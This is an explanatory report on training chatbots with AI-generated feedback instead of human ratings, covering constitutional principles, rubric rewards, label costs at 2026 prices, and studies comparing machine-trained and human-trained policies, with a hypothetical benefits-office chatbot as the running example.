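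The first stage produces better answers to imitate. The researchers gave a chatbot trained only to be helpful prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. They then asked it to criticise each answer according to one of the principles and to rewrite it. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the chatbot recommends an app. When asked for a critique, it responds that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and it then rewrites its answer to advise against it. The researchers repeated the critique and revision four times for each prompt, choosing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

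The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were still generally less harmful. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique made almost no difference. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might show how the model arrived at its revisions.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge model received both as options in a multiple-choice question, along with a randomly chosen principle and some worked examples. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities the judge assigned to "(A)" and "(B)" were used as a soft label. These labels helped train a reward model, which was then used for reinforcement learning in the usual way.

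When the judge reasoned first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and training on them made the policy's answers more extreme, so Bai and colleagues limited these labels to between 0.40 and 0.60. To match a label of 0.99, the reward model must score the two answers about 4.6 apart, whereas a label capped at 0.60 requires a gap of only 0.41.

This procedure used no human labels for harmlessness, but it still relied heavily on human work. The reward model trained on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness alongside 182,831 machine comparisons of harmlessness. People had also written 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and the chatbot that produced the first answers had learned from human ratings. A small team can now start from a released chatbot that already has this kind of training and supply only the principles, some examples and the prompts.

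Principles are also easier to change than a set of labels. When the trained chatbot sometimes reacted too harshly, Bai and colleagues rewrote the principles to discourage this. The change seemed to help, though they judged it only by reading the chatbot's answers. They had chosen the original principles in an ad hoc way and recommended that a wider group of people write future ones.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles for its chatbot Claude with a document that explains the reasons behind them. Claude uses the document to produce training data for its successors, including rankings of possible answers.

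### Scoring against a rubric

The same principle can apply to thousands of prompts, so it can't list the facts that a particular answer needs. A rubric can list them because it is a set of criteria often written for a single prompt. The judge checks an answer against each criterion. Lambert gives the example of a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric requires exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, along with softer qualities such as engaging language.

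Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned these checks into a reward:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

There are $k$ criteria. Criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

A language model wrote the rubrics, usually from a reference answer. One rubric was for a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The rubric listed giving that dose as an essential criterion and explaining the reason for it as an important one.

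Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. This generally worked better than the weighted sum, although a single score doesn't show which criteria the answer failed. They used this version to compare several sources of reward on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians.

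| Basis of the judge's score in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Given a reference answer, the model wrote rubrics that worked about as well as the human ones. A chatbot trained to imitate expert answers scored only 20.4% on HealthBench, so an organisation with a few thousand good answers may get better results by turning them into rubrics. However, the test probably favours rubric training, because HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics and Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge in both training and testing. Rubric training also helped on multiple-choice science questions, but by much less.

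Using one generic list of criteria for every prompt did worse than writing a rubric for each. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar weakness in machine-written rubrics, which tend to stress clarity and relevance and leave out specialist points. Experts could therefore focus on reference answers and missing facts. Fine-tuning how much each criterion counts seems less worthwhile, since removing the importance labels from Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics didn't lower the score.

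Model judges are fairly reliable at checking individual criteria. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time on whether an answer broke a given rule, and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. That comparison covered only 90 items.

Small projects can use the method too. *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with about seven expert-checked criteria each, and the judge cost about $12 for the whole training run. The trained model improved most on style, phrasing and format, but it still failed some of the factual criteria. A check with a second judge was inconclusive.

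Recent methods also revise the rubrics. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) improves them before training by testing them on machine-made pairs. *EvoRS* (2026) surveys other methods that update the criteria during training, using the policy's latest answers. This could help when the policy has learned to meet the old criteria but has developed new faults.

### A rubric for the benefits assistant

Suppose someone asks the benefits chatbot whether a part-time job will reduce their housing support. A caseworker could write five criteria, using the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave to their categories:

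| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Gives the correct income limit, which the criterion states | 1.0 |
| Asks how many people live in the household | 1.0 |
| Avoids promising an outcome | 0.9 |
| Says when and how to report the new job | 0.7 |
| Explains how to reach a caseworker | 0.3 |

The weights add up to 3.9. An answer that meets every criterion except the household question scores 2.9/3.9, or about 0.74. An answer that asks about the household but gives the wrong income limit gets the same score, although it could lead someone to turn down a job. The office could give zero to any answer with the wrong limit, or add a criterion with a negative weight for stating a wrong limit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise undesirable properties in this way.

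If the criterion includes the limit, the judge doesn't need to have learned the rules. When the limit changes, a caseworker edits one line and the office doesn't need to relabel any pairs.

The caseworkers don't have to write every rubric. *ARES* (2026) turns raw documents into questions with answers and rubrics, and the office could use its rulebook as the source. A model trained this way scored 6.4 points higher on HealthBench than one that learned from the documents by predicting the next token, and 15.5 points higher on a test of following instructions. Caseworkers would still have to check the generated answers and rubrics, because a rubric based on a misread rule would reward the wrong answer every time that question came up.

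If the rulebook is public, the office could use a powerful outside model to draft the rubrics and run a small judge on its own computers, so that its clients' queries stay there. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics made every judge they tested more accurate, and small judges improved the most. Rubrics help less with the second language, because the judge may misread the answers even when the criteria are in English.

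### Pairs with a built-in label

A team can sometimes avoid judging answers by producing one that should be better than the other. The office could ask its chatbot the housing question twice, once with an added instruction to give the income limit and name the right form, and once without. It would label the first answer as preferred and store both answers with the original question. The policy would learn to include these details without being told to. People supply only the instruction and some questions.

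A team can also take a good answer and edit it to make it worse. Gunjal and colleagues did this with answers that medical practitioners had approved for about 3,000 prompts. They used the resulting pairs to test judges, but the same procedure could produce training data. The Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 teams relied on the same idea when they paired a strong model's answers with a much weaker model's.

The label in such a pair is a guess, because the chatbot may ignore the extra instruction, or follow it and give the wrong limit. Someone should therefore check a sample of pairs. A program can check simple constraints, such as whether the answer names the form. As with human labels, if the two answers in a pair are too easy to tell apart, the model may learn only superficial differences.

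Which model writes the pairs can also matter. *RankJudge* (2026) generates pairs of conversations from documents and ranks judges by how well they handle them. When Claude Opus 4.7 generated the pairs, it rose from 11th to 3rd and GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th. The order of the other 19 judges barely changed.

### Models that judge their own answers

The judge can even be the model that is being trained. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with direct scoring of helpful chat, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model, and people still preferred the trained version to the original. A model that can't reliably write the best answer may still recognise it among several attempts. Even the smallest PaLM 2 model did better than chance, agreeing with people on 62.7% of summaries, and its random errors would partly cancel out over thousands of labels.

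Errors that the policy and the judge share go uncorrected. If the benefits chatbot still treats last year's income limit as current, it will give that limit in its answers and then approve it when judging them. Lambert adds that models tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models.

One remedy is to give the model more information when it judges than when it answers. Lambert describes how Cursor, which makes programming tools, had its Composer 2.5 model review its own attempts using a list of common bugs and insert a hint wherever it found one. Cursor then trained the model to write code without the hints as it would have with them. The benefits chatbot could similarly judge its own answers with the current income limits in its prompt.

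## What does each kind of feedback cost a small deployment?

A label usually costs a few cents or less from a model judge and often a dollar or more from a person. But a small deployment needs few labels, so setup costs, such as instructions and software, can matter more than the price per label.

### The 2023 estimate

Lee and colleagues estimated that a machine label for their Reddit summaries cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. Their own judge was PaLM 2, but for the machine figure they used the price of GPT-4, which was then $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. The judging prompt averaged 830 tokens and the judge's explanation 61, and each pair needed two calls, one for each order of the answers. In dollars:

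$$2 \times \frac{830 \times 0.03 + 61 \times 0.06}{1000} \approx 0.057$$

For the human label, they used the price of Google Cloud's labelling service, which averaged about $0.11 for every 50 words. A post and its two summaries came to 304 words:

$$\frac{304}{50} \times 0.11 \approx 0.67$$

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these calculations leave out the cost of training raters, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up a judge. When their judge reasoned before choosing, it had to read the whole prompt twice, and the machine calculation seems to include only one reading. Counting the second raises the price of a machine label to about $0.11, which makes it about six times cheaper than a human label instead of nearly twelve. Neither calculation covers collecting prompts, generating answers or checking labels.

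### Machine labels at 2026 prices

The table below repeats the calculation for machine feedback with prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* page (early October 2026) and OpenAI's price list (late September 2026). The short conversation has the same token counts as Lee and colleagues' example. In the long one, which is hypothetical, the judge reads 8,000 tokens, half of them instructions and benefit rules, and writes 400. In both, the judge makes its choice at the end of its explanation, so two calls are enough.

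| Judge | Price per million tokens, input / output | 1,000 labels, short conversation | 1,000 labels, long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.23 | $2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $2.27 | $20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $4.54 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $9.08 | $80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $22.70 | $200 |

At GPT-4's 2023 price, 1,000 short labels cost $57. Even the most expensive models here cost less than half that. The figures are approximate because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

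The length of the judge's reasoning can affect the price more than the length of the conversation, because output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. If Sonnet 5.5 wrote 1,000 tokens about each short pair instead of 61, the price of 1,000 labels would rise from $4.54 to about $23.

Both companies charge half price for batches of requests that can wait, and less for text they have recently processed, which helps when every prompt begins with the same instructions and rules. For Sonnet 5.5, reusing those 4,000 tokens would cut the price of 1,000 long labels from $40 to about $26, and batching would halve that to about $13. Keeping the processing inside the United States adds 10% to the price for recent models, which may matter to an office with confidential queries.

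Language affects the price too. Anthropic estimates that a token is about three-quarters of an English word, but notes that the count varies by language. If the same text takes twice as many tokens in the benefits office's second language, labels in that language will cost up to twice as much.

People also charge more for long conversations. The long example has 4,000 tokens of conversation and answers, or about 3,000 English words. A human rating of it would have cost about $6.60 at Google's 2023 rate, compared with four cents for Sonnet 5.5.

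### Paying for scores during training

A team buys preference labels once per round of training, because the reward model then scores the answers. With direct scoring, the team pays for every answer the judge scores, so the cost grows with the length and number of training runs.

Lee and colleagues went through their training prompts eight times. Assuming one answer per prompt each time, 5,000 prompts would produce 40,000 answers. At two cents a score, the price of one long call to Sonnet 5.5, scoring them would cost $800 per run. A team that needs five runs to find good settings would pay $4,000. The batch discount is unlikely to help, because training has to wait for the scores. A smaller judge or a shorter prompt can make direct scoring much cheaper.

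Someone also has to write the judging prompt, test it on real answers and compare the results with human labels. Most of the cost is staff time, and it is about the same whether the judge labels 500 pairs or 50,000. The office has to repeat some of this work when it changes judges, since a prompt that worked with one model may work less well with another.

### What raters earn

Pay for human raters varies widely. Mercor, which hires professionals to train and evaluate AI models, advertised jobs paying from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, according to the Fortune article *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026). Mercor gives its average as $86 an hour. Few people earn close to the $1,000 an hour in the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). The payroll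 company Deel cites a report in which 30.3% of AI trainers earned $15–20 an hour and only 6.1% earned $100 or more.

For general work, Built In, a technology jobs site, lists pay of $20–40 an hour at Alignerr and up to $25 an hour for English-language writers at Mindrift.

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects advertised rates from companies' job boards and shows how much they differ between companies. The table gives the lowest and highest company medians on December 4, 2026.

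| Field | Lowest median, per hour | Highest median, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |

Some of this spread comes from companies hiring in different countries, but AITraining.jobs still found medians from $24 to $300 for roles open to US residents in law, medicine and finance combined. These roles presumably involve very different work, from routine checks to writing problems that the best models can't solve. A small team therefore can't look up the going rate for an expert and needs quotes for its own task.

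The price of a label depends on the rater's hourly rate and how long each comparison takes. If a comparison takes six minutes, a lawyer paid $20 an hour costs $2 per label, and one paid $141 an hour costs about $14. Collecting three votes on every pair would triple the price. These figures include only the raters' earnings, so a team that buys labels through a supplier also pays the supplier's margin.

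### Contracts and delivery

Before people can label anything, a team has to recruit them, write instructions, give them practice and build or rent a rating page. Suppliers can do much of this work, but Lambert writes that they favour large budgets and well-known names, so a newcomer can struggle to get data quickly. Suppliers often discount the first batches to win repeat business, which makes a trial order a poor guide to the later price.

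Lambert describes data suppliers that failed to deliver what they had promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action. A small organisation may not be able to afford such a dispute. Default contract terms also often stop the buyer from openly releasing the data, so a group of benefits offices that hoped to share their labels would have to negotiate this in advance.

A supplier takes weeks to deliver labels even when all goes well. Lambert's $500,000 example takes six weeks, plus the wait for a booking. Using existing staff instead is also slow. If four caseworkers each spend five hours a week on labelling, 400 hours of work takes 20 weeks. An AI judge could produce the same number of labels within days, and probably sooner.

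### Fixed cost and price per label

The total cost of feedback has a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of labels:

$$C = F + pn \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{B - F}{p}$$

Here $C$ is the total cost, $F$ is the fixed cost, $p$ is the price per label and $n$ is the number of labels. The second equation gives the number of labels that a budget $B$ can buy. If the team has to throw away a share $d$ of its labels, each usable label costs $p/(1-d)$. If a supplier has a minimum contract, the team pays at least that amount, however few labels it wants.

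The benefits office has $20,000, so that minimum rules out a supplier like the one in Lambert's example. It could still recruit crowd raters directly, use its own caseworkers or set up a judge. The following figures are assumptions, and the office would need to replace them with its own:

- **Crowd raters** cost $24 an hour including the platform's fee and take five minutes per pair, so a label costs $2. The fixed cost is $4,000. Of this, $1,800 pays caseworkers to label 400 pairs for checking the raters, and the rest covers instructions, a rating page and questions without personal details.
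- **Caseworkers** cost $45 an hour including overheads and take six minutes per pair, or $4.50 a label. Instructions, practice and the rating page cost $2,000.
- **The judge** is Sonnet 5.5 at the long-conversation price of four cents a label. The fixed cost is $8,000, which includes the same 400 caseworker labels, prompt design, preparing the benefit rules and a privacy review.

| | Crowd raters | Caseworkers | Judge |
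|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $4,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Price per label | $2.00 | $4.50 | $0.04 |
| Cost of 1,000 labels | $6,000 | $6,500 | $8,040 |
| Cost of 5,000 labels | $14,000 | $24,500 | $8,200 |
| Labels for $20,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 300,000 |

On these assumptions, the judge is the most expensive choice for 1,000 labels. It becomes cheaper than caseworkers at about 1,350 labels and cheaper than crowd raters at about 2,000. These break-even points depend heavily on the fixed costs. If the office could set up the judge for $4,000, the judge would be cheaper than crowd raters from the first label.

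The office can't really use 300,000 machine labels, because it receives only 240,000 questions a year. Labelling one pair for each of a month's 20,000 questions would cost $800, or $8,800 with the fixed cost. The remaining $11,200 would buy nearly 2,500 more caseworker labels.

A low price per label helps most when labels go out of date. Suppose the office trains its chatbot in three rounds and wants fresh pairs each time. The judge can label 20,000 pairs per round for $2,400 across all three, while the caseworkers' 4,000 labels, split between the rounds, come to about 1,300 each. The caseworkers' labels would also take 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work by someone who would otherwise be helping clients.

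Labels from the three sources aren't interchangeable. Crowd raters don't know the benefit rules, so 8,000 of their labels could be less useful to the office than 1,000 from caseworkers, at least for judging whether an answer is correct.

### Limits on training with a model's outputs

When a model judges which of two answers is better, its choice is an output of that model. The provider's terms on outputs can therefore apply to synthetic preferences, even if the provider's model wrote none of the chatbot's answers.

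As of 2025, the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all barred customers from using their services to develop competing models. It isn't clear whether this covers a benefits chatbot. The office doesn't sell the chatbot, and the chatbot answers a narrow range of questions, but clients could have asked ChatGPT the same questions.

OpenAI's business terms had an exception for models that mainly classify or organise data, provided the customer kept them in-house. A reward model might qualify because it only scores answers, but a chatbot trained against it is less likely to. The terms also let customers use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models, but OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users.

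Providers revise their terms, so the office should read the current version and ask for written permission before it trains anything. Using a model only to test the chatbot raises fewer problems, because its outputs don't go into training.

An open-weight judge is a model whose parameters anyone can download. If the office runs one on its own computers, the model's licence applies instead of the provider's terms of service. Many open-weight models use the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, and neither restricts what people do with the outputs. Meta's licence for Llama 2, however, prohibited using its outputs to improve other language models. The licence for Llama 3.1 allowed this, but anyone who distributed the resulting model had to begin its name with "Llama".

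If the office runs a judge on a rented machine, it also has to pay by the hour. If the machine cost $3 an hour and judged 1,000 pairs in that time, each label would cost 0.3 cents. The office would pay the same $3 for an hour when the machine sat idle, and it would need someone to keep the system working.

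## Do chatbots trained on machine feedback match those trained on human ratings?

On general tasks such as summarising a post or giving everyday advice, chatbots trained on machine feedback have usually done about as well as those trained on human ratings, and sometimes better. There is less evidence for specialist work. Many of the studies also use a model to judge which chatbot is better, and this may favour chatbots that learned from models.

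### The Google experiment

Lee and colleagues made the cleanest comparison because they changed the labels and kept almost everything else the same. They trained chatbots for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. Every chatbot started from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a much smaller model than the judge, PaLM 2 Large.

People then evaluated the policies on prompts held back from training. For summaries and helpful replies, they ranked the policies' answers without ties. For harmlessness, many answers were equally safe, so they marked each one as harmful or harmless. Three people judged each of about 2,000 sets of answers.

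In the table below, the starting model is the policy before reinforcement learning. The first six rows show win rates, and the last three show the share of answers that people judged harmless.

| Task and comparison | Raw result | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: machine labels against starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human labels against starting model | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: machine labels against human labels | 50% | 47% |
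| Helpful chat: machine labels against starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful chat: human labels against starting model | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful chat: machine labels against human labels | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless chat: starting model | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless chat: human labels | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless chat: machine labels | 88% | 91% |

The correction matters because both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model (just over 160 characters, compared with 132). Lee and colleagues fitted a formula that used the ratio of two summaries' lengths to predict which one people would prefer, then used it to estimate the win rate for summaries of equal length. This removed more than half of the trained policies' advantage over the starting model. The policies trained on human and machine labels lost about the same amount, so they still roughly tied.

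A tie here means the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. For example, if a comparison used 500 prompts, a measured win rate of 50% would be consistent with a true rate from about 46% to 54%.

The 12-point lead on harmlessness was statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the chatbot trained on machine feedback gave better answers overall, because a chatbot that refused every request would score close to 100% on this measure.

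Lee and colleagues also read some of the summaries themselves and found that the human-trained policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as the writer's age, while the machine-trained one sometimes wrote run-on sentences. When people rated 70 examples without knowing which policy wrote them, the two policies did not differ significantly in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

### Why did a less accurate reward model work as well?

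The reward models trained on machine labels were worse at predicting which answers people had chosen:

| Task | Trained on human labels | Trained on machine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Helpful chat | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Harmless chat | 72.1% | 69.7% |

It seems odd that the policies then tied on two tasks and the machine-trained one won on the third. This is probably partly because this test favours human labels. The test labels came from the same datasets as the human training labels, so a reward model could score well by learning the habits of those particular raters, which wouldn't necessarily matter to the people who evaluated the finished policies.

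The test also uses old pairs of answers, whereas reinforcement learning depends on how the reward model scores the policy's new answers. One reward model for the benefits chatbot might predict caseworkers' choices better than another because it has learned which greetings they like. If both favour answers that ask about household size, they could still improve the chatbot about equally.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several earlier experiments in which more accurate reward models did not reliably produce stronger policies. Lee and colleagues saw the same thing when they compared two prompts for judging summaries. The detailed prompt with reasoning produced the better policy, even though its reward model was 74.2% accurate and the short prompt's was 77.9% accurate.

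The quality of the labels still matters. The detailed prompt's labels had agreed with people slightly more often than the short prompt's, so the judge's agreement rate was a better guide here than the reward model's accuracy. This comparison covers only one pair of policies, though.

The accuracy gap may also be smaller with newer judges. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's labels had a starting accuracy of 74.7% on Anthropic's chat data and 78.8% on Reddit summaries, although its tests were not identical to Google's.

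### How much human data the experiment used

The Google experiment did not test a low-data deployment. The summary dataset had 92,000 human comparisons, and each chat dataset had more than 40,000. Lee and colleagues replaced the labels but kept the prompts and answers that earlier projects had collected. They also drew the prompts for reinforcement learning from large existing datasets.

Human data also helped in less obvious ways. The starting model for summaries had been trained on 123,000 Reddit posts with summaries written by people. For each task, Lee and colleagues chose the judging prompt whose results best matched several thousand human labels. A new service would have far fewer labels to use in choosing its prompt.

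This makes the result more impressive in one respect, because the machine labels matched a very large supply of human ones. At Lee and colleagues' estimate of $0.67 each, 92,000 human labels would cost about $62,000, three times the benefits office's whole budget. If the office already had suitable questions and pairs of answers, a machine judge might therefore replace labels it couldn't afford. The experiment doesn't show how well training would work if a model also had to invent the questions.

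### Would copying a stronger model work just as well?

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that machine feedback was getting undue credit for improving chatbots. Many open chatbots had first learned to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then trained on preferences from GPT-4, a stronger model. The second stage might have helped because it used a stronger model, and imitating GPT-4's answers might have worked just as well.

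To test this, they trained several open models on the same prompts in three ways:

- **Imitating GPT-3.5:** the model learned from GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
- **Adding GPT-4's feedback:** the model imitated GPT-3.5 on 10% of the prompts, then used DPO with GPT-4's preferences on the rest.
- **Imitating GPT-4:** the model learned from GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, with no preference training.

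GPT-4 then compared each chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model. For nearly every model, adding GPT-4's feedback to imitation of GPT-3.5 raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But imitating GPT-4 without any feedback did as well or better for every model. When GPT-4 supplied both the initial examples and the preferences, the feedback added little or nothing. Experiments with Claude in place of GPT-4 gave similar results.

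The result was surprising because GPT-4 was also the evaluator, which should have given the chatbot trained on GPT-4's preferences an advantage.

A toy problem from Sharma and colleagues suggests one reason. Out of 100 possible answers, the teacher usually gave one near the 80th percentile for quality, and the student one near the 40th. Imitating the teacher worked better than learning from correct preferences between the student's own answers. The student rarely produced a very good answer, so training on those preferences seldom reinforced one.

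The objection does not explain Google's tie, because both of Google's policies for each task started from the same model and a weak start would have affected them equally. A weak start could explain some of the policies' improvement over that model, at least for summaries. The starting model had learned from summaries written by Reddit users, and people preferred the trained policies' summaries to the Reddit users' about 80% of the time. Imitating summaries by PaLM 2 Large might have brought a similar improvement.

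Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to human feedback, because people find comparing answers easier than writing good ones. A strong model, however, can use less computation to write an answer than to read and compare two.

A small team with access to a strong model should therefore try imitation before setting up a judge, if the model's terms allow it. The office could give the model the benefit rules, have it answer a few thousand questions, check a sample and fine-tune its chatbot on the answers.

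### Can a weak judge teach a chatbot?

Machine feedback can improve a policy even when the judge is no better than the policy, which suggests that it does more than pass on a stronger model's abilities. Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 Extra-Small, their least accurate judge, to label the summaries. People preferred the trained policy to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the large judge supplied the labels, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. After correction for length, both figures were 59%.

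Scoring answers directly during training worked even better. With the same small judge, the win rate for summaries rose to 74%, or 65% after the length correction. For helpful chat, the policy trained on scores from its own starting model had a win rate of 66%.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used no judge. They started with the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 before its preference training. For each prompt, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 1.5-billion-parameter one each wrote an answer. The researchers assumed that the larger model's answer was better and trained Tülu 3 on the pairs with DPO.

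The model's average score on 11 standard tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data instead raised it to 63.0, but that data used answers from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements. Relabelling the small models' pairs with GPT-4o gave a slightly lower average than their original labels, at 62.9.

Imitation would not have worked here. In a related experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 63.9 on eight tests, on pairs of answers from weaker models. Imitating the preferred answers lowered its average to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. Sharma and colleagues' advice to imitate therefore depends on having answers better than the chatbot's own.

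Training on preferences can work with weak answers because the model learns a direction of improvement. Geng and colleagues showed this in an experiment on bold section headings. Their model normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer. It wrote 4.4 after learning to imitate answers with three headings, but 81.1 after learning to prefer three headings over two, turning nearly every word into a heading. Learning a direction can therefore also push a harmless preference much too far.

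They also proved a version of the idea for a simple classifier. The classifier's parameters form a vector, and $\theta^*$ is the direction of the correct answer. The better teacher points along $\theta_c$ and the worse one along $\theta_r$. If all three vectors have length 1, then

$$\langle \theta_c - \theta_r,\ \theta^* \rangle = \alpha_c - \alpha_r$$

The angle brackets denote how far one vector points along another, and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the two teachers' alignments with the correct direction. If these are 0.3 and 0.1, both teachers are poor, but moving towards the first and away from the second still gives a push of 0.2 in the correct direction.

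The proof also requires that the teachers' errors do not reinforce the student's existing errors too strongly. This is usually true when there are many parameters and the errors are unrelated, but language models trained on similar web text may share errors.

The gap in quality between the paired answers also has to be large enough. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the benefit levelled off once the average gap reached about 0.55 points. Training on answers from a 72-billion-parameter model paired with those from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made the policy worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that the rejected answers were so good that the policy learned to avoid useful behaviour. Their experiments included no comparison with human labels, and several tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding, so the experiments don't show how users would rate the trained model.

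*Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) compared a weak judge's labels with human labels. Tao and Li trained a 125-million-parameter judge on some of the human labels in Anthropic's chat data, then used it to label the remaining pairs. Policies trained on the judge's labels matched or beat policies trained on human labels for the same pairs, according to a separate reward model. When GPT-4 compared the policies' responses to 100 prompts, the win rates were close to 50%.

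The judge achieved this even though it agreed with the human labels only 60.6% of the time. When they disagreed, the separate reward model scored the judge's choice higher in 44.3% of cases, so many of these pairs were probably close calls. This may also partly explain why Google's less accurate reward models worked so well.

But the labels may have had little effect on the score. Tao and Li also trained a policy using only the pairs where the judge contradicted people. Its reward still rose by 1.79 points over the untrained model, compared with 2.61 with all the judge's labels. Their training began by imitating the preferred answers, so much of either gain may have come from learning to write like a chatbot.

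The judge was also trained on human labels, about 6,000 of them (a sixteenth of the data) even in the smallest version of the experiment. That may be why its feedback could be better for training chatbots than feedback from GPT-4, which had only a written prompt to guide it.

How well a chatbot copes with imperfect labels can depend on the training method. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), a small classifier labelled pairs of answers using a language model's internal activations. Four people compared chatbots trained on these labels with ones trained on 50,000 original labels. With DPO, the chatbots trained on the classifier's labels did worse. Gemma 3 4B, for example, won 22% of the time and lost 61%. With IPO, a related training method, another model did better on the classifier's labels than on the originals. Each comparison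 used only about 40 pairs of answers, so the results give a small team reason to try both methods but don't prove that IPO is better.

### What the same money buys

Lee and colleagues gave each method the same number of labels, but a small team is more likely to have a fixed budget. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on a fixed budget in *Human or Synthetic?*, using three open base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They estimated that each human example cost $1.30 and each machine-made one between one and two cents. For helpful chat, $100 bought 76 human examples or about 9,800 machine-made ones.

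Machine-made data was at least as good as human ratings at every budget from $100 to $1,000. Most of its improvement came within the first few hundred dollars, and the Olmo 3 7B model's win rate on helpful chat even fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000.

Human data was competitive only at a much higher cost. On helpful chat, the best human dataset, HelpSteer3, beat the best result from machine-made data for two of the three models, but only with $13,000 worth of examples. On summaries, human data never matched machine-made data. With $13,000 worth of human data, Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 59%, compared with 72% for its best result with machine-made data.

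A small amount of human data could even make a model worse. This is how Qwen 2.5 7B did on summaries as Banerjee and colleagues added human examples:

| Human examples | Estimated cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

They suggest that a little training damaged a skill the model already had, before there was enough data to improve it. Another possible reason is that the human examples were old. Banerjee and colleagues had each model imitate the preferred answers before using DPO. In the human data, the preferred summaries came from OpenAI's 2020 project, while the machine-made summaries came from a much newer model.

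The experiment replaced the prompts and answers along with the labels, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the labels. This is a version of the problem Sharma and colleagues identified. The experiment is still useful to a team choosing between ready-made human data and generating its own, but less so to a team that wants people to label its chatbot's latest answers. Such a team would also normally start with a finished chatbot instead of a base model, and a few hundred labels might affect a finished chatbot quite differently.

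Another model, gpt-oss-20b, scored each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. Two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons for each task. They agreed with the model 66–78% of the time. They agreed with each other 80% of the time on helpful chat and 60% on summaries. The model therefore seems about as reliable as another person, although 50 comparisons per task is a small sample.

Human datasets also differed a lot from each other. The Stanford Human Preferences data, which treats votes on Reddit comments as preferences, left every model worse than before training. Banerjee and colleagues mainly blame the votes, which reward jokes and early visibility as well as helpfulness. But Lee and colleagues had tried the same data with both human and machine labels, and neither gave a meaningful improvement after correction for length. Forum comments may themselves be poor examples for a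 chatbot, whether people or machines label them.

### Specialist subjects

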